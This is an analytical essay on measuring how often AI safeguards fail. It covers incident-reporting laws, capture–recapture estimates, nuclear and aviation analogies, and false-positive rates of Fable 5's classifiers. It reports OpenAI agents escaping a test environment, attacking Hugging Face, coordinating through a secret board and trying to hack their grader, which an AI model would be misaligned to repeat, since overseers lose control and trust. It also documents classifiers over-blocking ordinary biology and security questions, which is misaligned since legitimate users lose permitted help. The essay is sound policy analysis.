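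In 2025 a hacking group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic eventually detected and disrupted the campaign. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines this case and nine others. Anthropic's rules and safeguards covered these users, so the harmful requests that Claude answered were missed dangers. A regulator that counts requests would probably find a great many misses, while one that counts accounts might find none, because Anthropic did catch the group, though late. Setting a time limit in advance would settle whether a late detection counts as a miss. For instance, an account could count as missed if it is still active a day after its first harmful request.

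The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which its models examined methods of attack. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that OpenAI normally tests in isolated environments but had not applied its restrictions on high-risk cyber activity this time. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

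If that is right, the absence of those guardrails was a gap in coverage, and the incident doesn't count towards their false negative rate. But the isolated environment was also a restriction, and it did apply to these agents. It was meant to keep them away from other people's systems and it failed, so the incident counts as a false negative for the isolation. OpenAI's claim about its guardrails also deserves some caution, because the company is judging them on an attack it already understands, and guardrails that detect an attack may not stop it in time.

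Some incidents fit neither description. OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treat the AI as a possible means of detection, not as a cause of the attack. If the AI was not a cause, blocking the conversations would not have prevented the shooting. Failures to warn may well be worth recording, but they aren't errors in restricting AI.

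### From a count of incidents to a rate

Estimating a false negative rate from incidents requires the number of dangers stopped as well as the number missed, and an incident count includes only some of the misses. If a company learns of 8 misses in a year and one miss in five comes to light, it probably had about 40. Its false negative rate would then be about 5% if it also stopped 760 dangerous requests, but about 40% if it stopped only 60. A popular model that attracts many attackers could therefore have more incidents than a rival while stopping a larger share of attacks.

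The company can't tell from its log how many dangerous requests the classifier stopped, because most of the requests it blocks are harmless. In the million-request example, reviewers who checked a random 1,000 of the 10,094 blocks would expect to find about 9 dangerous requests. From those 9, they could conclude that the classifier had stopped between about 40 and 170 dangerous requests in total. Even if they knew that it had missed exactly 5, the false negative rate could be anywhere from 3% to 11%. Reviewing all the blocks would remove this uncertainty if the reviewers could recognise every dangerous request.

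The two numbers also have to cover the same type of risk, the same model and the same period. For example, the number of cyberattacks that got past one model can't be compared with the number of biology requests blocked on another.

### What developers must report

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mostly for harm that has already occurred.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reports | Near-misses |
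|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Stand-alone high-risk systems covered from 2 December 2027 | Varies with the incident | Generally not covered |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not for stolen weights or loss of control |

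The EU's definition of a reportable incident is the broadest. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. However, the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before December 2027.

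The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the European Commission still doesn't seem to have a full count. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

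- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, such as a cyberattack by a model without human oversight that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

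Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Under the first category in SB 53, developers have to report an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues say the category also covers property damage, but that wording comes from the part of the law that protects whistleblowers. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that category, although an employee who warned the authorities might have legal protection.

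The Hugging Face attack shows how much the definition leaves out. Anthropic's chief executive notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the first three categories probably don't apply. The fourth might, because Fortune reports that the agents coordinated through a secret messaging board, and Amodei adds that they tried to hack the system grading their performance. The incident happened during a test, but the test was about cyberattacks, not about whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Whether OpenAI had to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents therefore depends on the interpretation of one clause.

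New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't delay its report by putting off a formal finding. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

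California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If California's summary contains no incidents, readers will know that developers reported no deaths or disasters, but not how often their safeguards failed.

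Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have made useful information hard to find among irrelevant reports. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as regulators learn. I think this is sensible for deciding which incidents need an urgent response, but poor for measuring missed dangers. A regulator could keep the 72-hour rule for disasters and collect reports of lesser failures through a short quarterly form.

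### What public incident databases show

Until official counts appear, most of the evidence comes from public databases. The largest study of how AI incidents relate to reporting duties is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). It covers 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, selected from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It excludes malicious misuse, so its results describe systems that went wrong in use, not attackers who got past a safeguard.

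Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73 to be relevant. This figure shows how little an outsider can learn about reporting from public records, but it doesn't measure compliance. The researchers used automated searches for words about reporting in the incident records, and a company's confidential letter to a regulator would leave no such words. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also did not yet apply, and the database is worldwide and includes many incidents outside Europe.

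The study also found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had revealed the other 456. The share of failures that companies find could be much higher than 5%, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reaches a public database. For example, if 2% of the incidents found by companies and 50% of those found by outsiders became public, companies would have found about 1,200 incidents and outsiders about 900.

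Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the others. They acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they used the way an incident was detected as one sign of compliance, so incidents detected internally were bound to show more of it.

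#### Testing the criteria on real incidents

A regulator also needs rules for deciding which incidents deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten cases. The criteria include whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether a near-miss exposed a weakness that other systems share. Five cases qualified for an international response and two for an alert. The other three required no international action.

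The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign, and less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would have triggered an international response, so Gomez and colleagues grouped them as one incident with a shared cause. SB 53 has no provision for grouping incidents this way, but EU rules already require banks to do so for computer failures.

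Even grouping can't turn a constant harm into a discrete event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as a reportable incident, developers would have to report it every week, but excluding it would leave out a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track such figures continuously and report abnormal changes, much as banks do with fraud losses.

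Their test doesn't give an error rate for the criteria, because they chose the ten cases themselves, all already public, and had no independent judgement of which ones deserved a response. Another team might also have scored the cases differently. On the written severity scale, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the escalation level in any single category, so both results depended on judging the combined harm.

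### Estimating the incidents nobody has listed

Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. The same method, called capture–recapture, works for incidents. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m appear on both, then

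estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one list has 120 incidents and another has 80, with 24 in common, the first list includes 30% of the second list's incidents. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.30, or 400. The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so about 224 are missing from both. Because the size of the overlap depends partly on chance, the total could be anywhere from about 280 to 500.

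The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists based on the same news stories violate that assumption. Suppose that 100 of the 400 incidents made the news, and that each list includes 60% of those but only 5% of the other 300. Each list then has 75 incidents, and the two lists share about 37. The formula gives a total of about 150, well under half of the real number, because both lists contain mostly incidents that made the news.

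This is probably the situation with AI. The OECD's monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in news reports, and the AI Incident Database also relies heavily on the press. An estimate based on these sources would be better treated as a minimum.

Other problems raise the estimate. If one list covers mostly cyberattacks and the other mostly biased hiring software, they will share few incidents however complete each is. Matching errors have the same effect. If an analyst fails to recognise 8 of the 24 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 16 and the estimate rises from 400 to 600. State regulators should therefore compare the confidential reports with public databases before they remove the details needed for matching.

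A better second list would come from victims. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, when it knew only that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A regulator could compare security breaches reported by victims with incidents reported by AI developers. The lists wouldn't be fully independent, since a developer is more likely to come forward once the victim has gone public. They also wouldn't help with incidents that nobody could have reported, such as an attack that the victim never noticed.

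### When no disaster has happened

Capture–recapture needs some incidents to compare. For the worst dangers, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, there may be none, and a regulator can then only estimate an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%.

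The limit is reliable only if the trials include just the dangerous requests. If a classifier has handled a million requests without a known disaster, but only 100 of them were dangerous, the limit on its false negative rate is about 3%, rather than 3 in a million. If each miss has only a one in five chance of being discovered, the limit rises to about 15%.

For catastrophes, each trial is usually a year, so there are very few trials. After ten years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30% a year (the exact figure is 26%, because the rule overestimates slightly when trials are few). Getting the limit below 1% would take about 300 such years with the same models, safeguards and attackers. No regulator will ever have that record, because AI models change every few months.

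### Scoring near-misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators had the same difficulty, because reactor meltdowns are too rare to count. They learned to use near-misses after one went largely unnoticed. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators worked out what was wrong in about 20 minutes, and the reactor survived. In 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to realise the valve was open, and part of the core melted.

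Since then the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined operating events as possible precursors to an accident. Its analysts estimate the probability that each event would have damaged the reactor core. They take whatever failed as given and include the chance that the equipment that worked could have failed too. Imagine that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the second had a 3% chance of failing too, and operators would then have had a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the event had a 0.3% chance of becoming an accident.

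The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls an event a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, leaving only a thin liner. Nothing had leaked out through the hole, but the NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

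Adding up these probabilities gives a rough accident rate. In an invented example, 1,000 reactor-years produce no accidents but 46 precursors:

| Precursors | Chance that each became an accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 6 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Total: 46 | | 0.015 |

The estimate is 0.015 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or 1.5 in 100,000. The rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 300 in 100,000. The precursor estimate is far more informative because it uses what is known about each remaining safeguard. It is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on how accurate the safeguards' estimated failure probabilities are.

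It is dangerous to assume that safeguards fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all of the emergency generators. Multiplying together each generator's chance of breaking down on its own would have made this look almost impossible. AI safeguards may also fail together. A request disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also get past the system that looks for misuse afterwards, especially if the company trained both on the same examples.

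### How aviation gets people to report

Precursor analysis works only if analysts learn of the near-misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

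The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names and identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Pilots are therefore usually safer reporting an honest mistake than staying silent. International rules also require investigators to examine serious near-misses to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

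Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers are usually the only people who can see a hazard before it does harm, and have the least institutional incentive to report it. SB 53 keeps reports confidential and fines large developers up to $1 million for failing to report, but it offers no immunity for what a report reveals. A fine works only if the regulator can discover that an incident went unreported, which is hard when nobody was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest combining mandatory reporting with safe harbours or other incentives.

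For AI, a waiver could cover near-misses that a developer reports promptly and then fixes, but not deliberate violations or harm that has already happened. The waiver would make the reports more useful for finding weaknesses, though not for calculating rates. Aviation's voluntary reports, for example, have never shown how often pilots make mistakes, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report theirs.

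### Scoring reported safeguard failures

The closest AI equivalent to a nuclear precursor is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. When a friendly researcher finds one and tells the developer, no harm has resulted, but the safeguard has failed and an attacker might have found the same technique first.

Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with five levels from "None" to "Critical". Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

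Any trend depends heavily on how many times more serious we count each severity level than the one below it. In this invented record, the last three columns add up all the jailbreaks, counting a Low one as 1 and multiplying by 3, 5 or 10 respectively at each higher level.

| Year | Low | Medium | High | All reports | Total if ×3 | Total if ×5 | Total if ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 2 | 52 | 88 | 140 | 340 |
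| Second | 80 | 8 | 1 | 89 | 113 | 145 | 260 |

The number of reports rises by 71%. But total severity rises by 28% if each level is counted as 3 times as bad as the one below, barely changes if the multiple is 5, and falls by 24% if it is 10. A company that wants to use the scale to show progress would have to choose the multiple before seeing the results.

The scale measures seriousness, whereas the NRC estimates the probability of an accident. To estimate that probability, a developer would need the chance that an attacker obtains the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, the chance that the attacker then builds a working attack, and the chance that every remaining safeguard fails. If these were 10%, 20% and 25%, the jailbreak would have had a 0.5% chance of ending in a successful attack. Two of Anthropic's four scores relate to the first two steps, but nobody has yet published the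 data needed to turn them into probabilities. The NRC, by contrast, has decades of records of how often generators fail to start.

A jailbreak's score also depends on what attackers could do without it. As Anthropic explains, a jailbreak that allowed a model to find a notorious software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw. It would score zero today, because every security scanner detects that flaw. This is the right way to measure the added danger, and much of the argument over the Fable 5 order was about this comparison. But it means average severity can fall because other companies' tools have improved, even if the safeguard fails as often as before. A regulator should therefore track the number of safeguard failures as well as their severity.

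Anthropic's draft also lets reviewers raise the provisional level but never lower it. This rule is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would make the final levels too high on average for estimating risk. Publishing both the provisional and final levels would solve this. Having outsiders score some of the jailbreaks without seeing the company's scores would also help, since a developer has an interest in calling its own failures minor.

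Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, could have caused catastrophic damage. His reasoning is similar to a nuclear analyst's, but an NRC analyst would ask how likely the incident itself was to end in disaster with the agents actually involved, while Amodei asks about a future incident with stronger agents. His question may matter more for policy, but the answer can't be added to a total of near-misses from 2026.

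### More danger or better reporting

The OECD's monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) treats this increase as a rapid escalation of risk and projects more than 2,500 a month by 2030 in its worst case. But journalists wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a monitor based on news reports would have recorded more incidents even if nothing else had changed.

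The objection is strong, but one way to test it is to repeat the capture–recapture estimate. Suppose the two lists of 120 and 80 incidents grow to 200 and 150 the next year, with 75 in common. Known incidents have risen by 56%, from 176 to 275, but the estimated total is still 400, so reporting has improved and the danger hasn't grown. If the overlap had been only 40, the estimate would have been 750, and better reporting alone would be a poor explanation for the increase. News coverage can distort this comparison too, so it works best when at least one list doesn't depend on the press.

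A second test is to compare incidents by severity. Deaths and large financial losses are hard to hide, so better reporting should mostly add minor incidents and near-misses. If minor reports triple while deaths stay the same, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both triple, danger has probably increased, although part of the increase may come from more people using AI. Dividing incidents by hours of use would show whether each hour had become riskier, but a regulator concerned with total harm would still want the total count.

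How a regulator handles reports can also change how many it receives. Cebrian and colleagues simulated an agency that receives reports from ordinary users, organised testing events and experts, and cannot investigate them all. When the agency dealt with the highest-priority risks first, it reduced serious risks more effectively but tended to neglect problems that ordinary users reported. Users who see no result may then stop reporting, and the agency could conclude from their silence that the problems had gone away. The simulation shows how this could happen, but it relies on assumed reporting rates, so it cannot establish how often it does.

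Changes in the law will have a similar effect. New York's duty to report starts on 1 January 2027, and incident counts may jump that month without any change in the models. A major incident can also make companies search their old records. Amodei mentions similar but less severe incidents at other AI companies, including Anthropic. If some of those were found only because people went looking after July, the count for 2026 will look worse than earlier years partly because nobody searched those years as carefully. Regulators can limit the confusion by recording when each incident happened, when someone discovered it and what prompted the search, and by asking companies to search a fixed sample of older logs in the same way.

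## Testing safeguards with cases whose right answer is known

A regulator can test a safeguard by sending it requests whose right answer is already known. This provides evidence sooner than counting incidents, which requires waiting for harm to occur and be reported. If testers send 1,000 harmless requests and the safeguard blocks 20, its false positive rate on that test is 2%. If they send 200 dangerous requests and 6 get through, its false negative rate is 3%. Testing this way avoids the selective labels problem, because the testers know the right answer whether or not the safeguard blocks the request.

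Testers need many cases to show that an error is rare. By the rule of three, they must send about 3,000 harmless requests and see none blocked to show that a safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous requests, they need about 300 different dangerous requests, which only experts can write, and the safeguard must catch them all.

The harder problem is whether the test resembles real use. Published figures for how often Claude Fable 5 does not answer harmless requests range from 0.01% to 100%, depending on who asked, what they asked, and whether the safety classifiers were on.

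### Fewer than 5% of sessions

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, with requests passed to the weaker Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions, mixes correct blocks with wrongful ones:

share flagged = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The detection rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. Solving for the false positive rate gives

false positive rate = (share flagged − base rate × detection rate) / (1 − base rate).

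The table applies this to a safeguard that flags exactly 5% of sessions and detects 95% of the dangerous ones.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Wrongful share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.99% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 81% |
| 3% | 2.2% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 5% |

The launch figure is an upper limit on the false positive rate as long as the safeguards flag dangerous sessions more often than harmless ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, quotes Varin Khera, a security executive at SECStrike.ai, calling it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate". That is close to right if dangerous sessions are very rare. If "dangerous" also covers vaccine research and penetration testing (attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses), several per cent of sessions could be dangerous, and far fewer of the flagged sessions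 would be mistakes.

### One average, many fields

Khera also said that in his company's own testing, legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often than that. Both claims can be true, because the overall share is an average weighted by how much each field uses the model. If 3% of sessions concern biology, and the classifiers flag 95% of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall share is 3% × 95% + 97% × 1%, or 3.8%. The model's developer can then truthfully report less than 5% even though a biologist finds the model almost unusable.

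Fable 5's launch was much like this. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally released the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though this was soon fixed. According to Silicon Canals, asking what a prion is had the same effect. Security staff had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model refused even to read a blog post if it was "tangentially cyber related" (SC Media). Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

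Complaints, like appeals, can't show how often this happens. A pseudonymous tester tried to measure it in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester used Claude Code to send Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, with each question sent separately.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
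| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

The overall block rate of 36% means little on its own, because the tester chose the subjects. Adding three more subjects like philosophy, which had no blocks, would have lowered it to 26%. The rates for each subject are more useful, even though 15 questions is a small sample. All 15 school biology questions were blocked, so the true rate for questions of this kind was very probably above 80%. The tester also stressed that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but the gap was only four questions, and one at least that large would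 arise by chance about one time in ten. Anthropic can also change the classifiers at any time, so the results may not hold for later versions.

Test results can be a poor guide to real use, as they were for computer security. None of the 15 exam questions triggered a block, yet security staff were complaining of blocks in their daily work. The exam questions cover concepts, while professionals ask the model to examine code or assess a vulnerability. Real conversations also contain more that can trigger a block. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the newer Opus models, that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text that somebody else wrote.

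*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects equally scattered results from professional evaluators. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one general index. It refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long projects and nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set. To apply these figures to real users, a regulator would need the block rate for each field and each field's share of the traffic.

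Testers also have to be able to see the blocks. Claude Code recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed it. Anthropic's safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI were even harder to test, because the company at first hid them from users. According to Goldman, Anthropic estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The argument has some merit, since attackers learn from the same signals as testers, but hiding the safeguards also meant that nobody outside the company could check the claim about false positives.

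### What the August revision changed

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, produced new training data from them and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and coursework, but questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

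An average can mislead here too. Suppose 85 of 100 biology requests are about homework and blood tests, and the other 15 come from drug researchers. If the old classifier blocked all 100 and the new one blocks only those 15, fallbacks drop by 85%, but the researchers' requests are all still blocked.

The 85% cut in false positives also doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more dangerous requests. A developer can reduce false positives by building a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, or by blocking less. Suppose the classifier from the million-request example, with the same bell-curve scores, started at a stricter threshold where it blocked 6.7% of harmless requests and missed 0.7% of dangerous ones. Loosening the threshold alone until false positives fell by 85%, to 1%, would raise the share of dangerous requests missed to 5%. A better classifier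 could achieve the same cut with no extra misses. Anthropic describes its revision as partly a better classifier and partly a boundary that blocks less. It says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate for either version. A regulator should ask for the false positive and miss rates of both versions, measured on the same test.

Changes in the rules complicate later comparisons. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Kelly reports Anthropic's figure that the model, released on 1 September, triggers about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model also allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of the reduction may come from a change of policy. To separate the effect of the policy change from any improvement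 in accuracy, a regulator could score both models against the June rules and then against the September rules.

### Which blocks count as mistakes

All these rates depend on what the safeguard is meant to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, which both attackers and security professionals do. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It doesn't intend to block benign uses, such as debugging, though the safety margin also blocks some of them.

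Here is an invented sample of 10,000 cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 100 | 98 |
| High-risk dual use | 900 | 855 |
| Low-risk dual use | 2,000 | 800 |
| Benign | 7,000 | 350 |

The classifier blocks 2,103 requests in total. How many of those blocks are mistakes depends on which categories count as harmless:

| Requests counted as harmless | False positive rate | Wrongful share |
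|---|---|---|
| All except prohibited uses | 20.3% | 95% |
| Low-risk dual use and benign | 12.8% | 55% |
| Benign only | 5.0% | 17% |

The first row counts every penetration tester as honest, which is too generous, and the second counts blocking them as correct. A professional with permission to test a hospital's network is harmless, so blocking them is a false positive, even if the developer can't tell them from an attacker. Programmes that verify users' identities could distinguish testers from attackers. Until they do, a developer should publish the false positive rate calculated both ways.

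The third row excludes low-risk dual use on the grounds that the developer blocked it on purpose. This is hard to defend, because most of those requests are harmless and the developer knows it. A developer could also abuse this exclusion. The margin includes some benign requests, so excusing every block in the margin could reduce the false positive rate to zero without changing any decisions. Anthropic, however, calls blocked benign requests false positives even when the margin caused them. It says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any previous launch.

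A developer could measure the margin's effect by running the same test at two thresholds, the one it uses and the one it would choose without a margin. In the million-request example, widening the margin raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5% and cut the false negative rate from 5% to 1%. One percentage point of the false positive rate then comes from the classifier's own error, and the other four result from the margin.

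The margin also affects the count of false negatives. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one behind that month's export-control order, reached only into the margin and so gave users nothing dangerous. If so, they shouldn't count as false negatives. But then blocking the same requests has to count as a false positive, because whether a request is dangerous doesn't depend on whether the classifier stops it.

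The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks, grouped in sets of three. The tasks in each set were nearly identical except for the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Each model's score was its refusal rate on the tightly controlled targets minus its rate on the ordinary proteins. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked first, with a gap of 79 percentage points, although six models refused more often overall.

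But those sensitive tasks still had a legitimate research purpose. If a model should help with them, Grok 4.20 wrongly refused at least 79% of them, and its first-place ranking reflects a serious fault.

### Tests that models now pass

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse, with no legitimate purpose attached, and sent each five times. This is a selection of the results from May 2026. Several of these developers have since released newer models.

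| Model | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% |
| GLM-5 | 73% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% |

A model that helps with nearly all of these requests plainly has weak safeguards in this field, but a perfect score is less conclusive evidence of strong ones. Weidener and colleagues put the true refusal rate for the models with perfect scores between 95% and 100%. Their calculation treats the 75 attempts as independent, although there were only 15 different requests. If each request is counted once, the rate could be as low as about 80%.

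Models now pass nearly all tests that use harmless requests. The best-known are XSTest, with 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic tests of this kind. Such tests can still detect when a model gets much worse, but they can no longer rank the good ones. The prompts are also public, so a developer can train on them.

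That study also recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models, an important distinction for Fable 5. Anthropic tests its models in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but without the classifiers that run in the finished product. The table shows the error rates, first for the model alone and then with the standing instructions it receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

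| Model | Harmless refused, model alone | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful not handled safely, model alone | Harmful not handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

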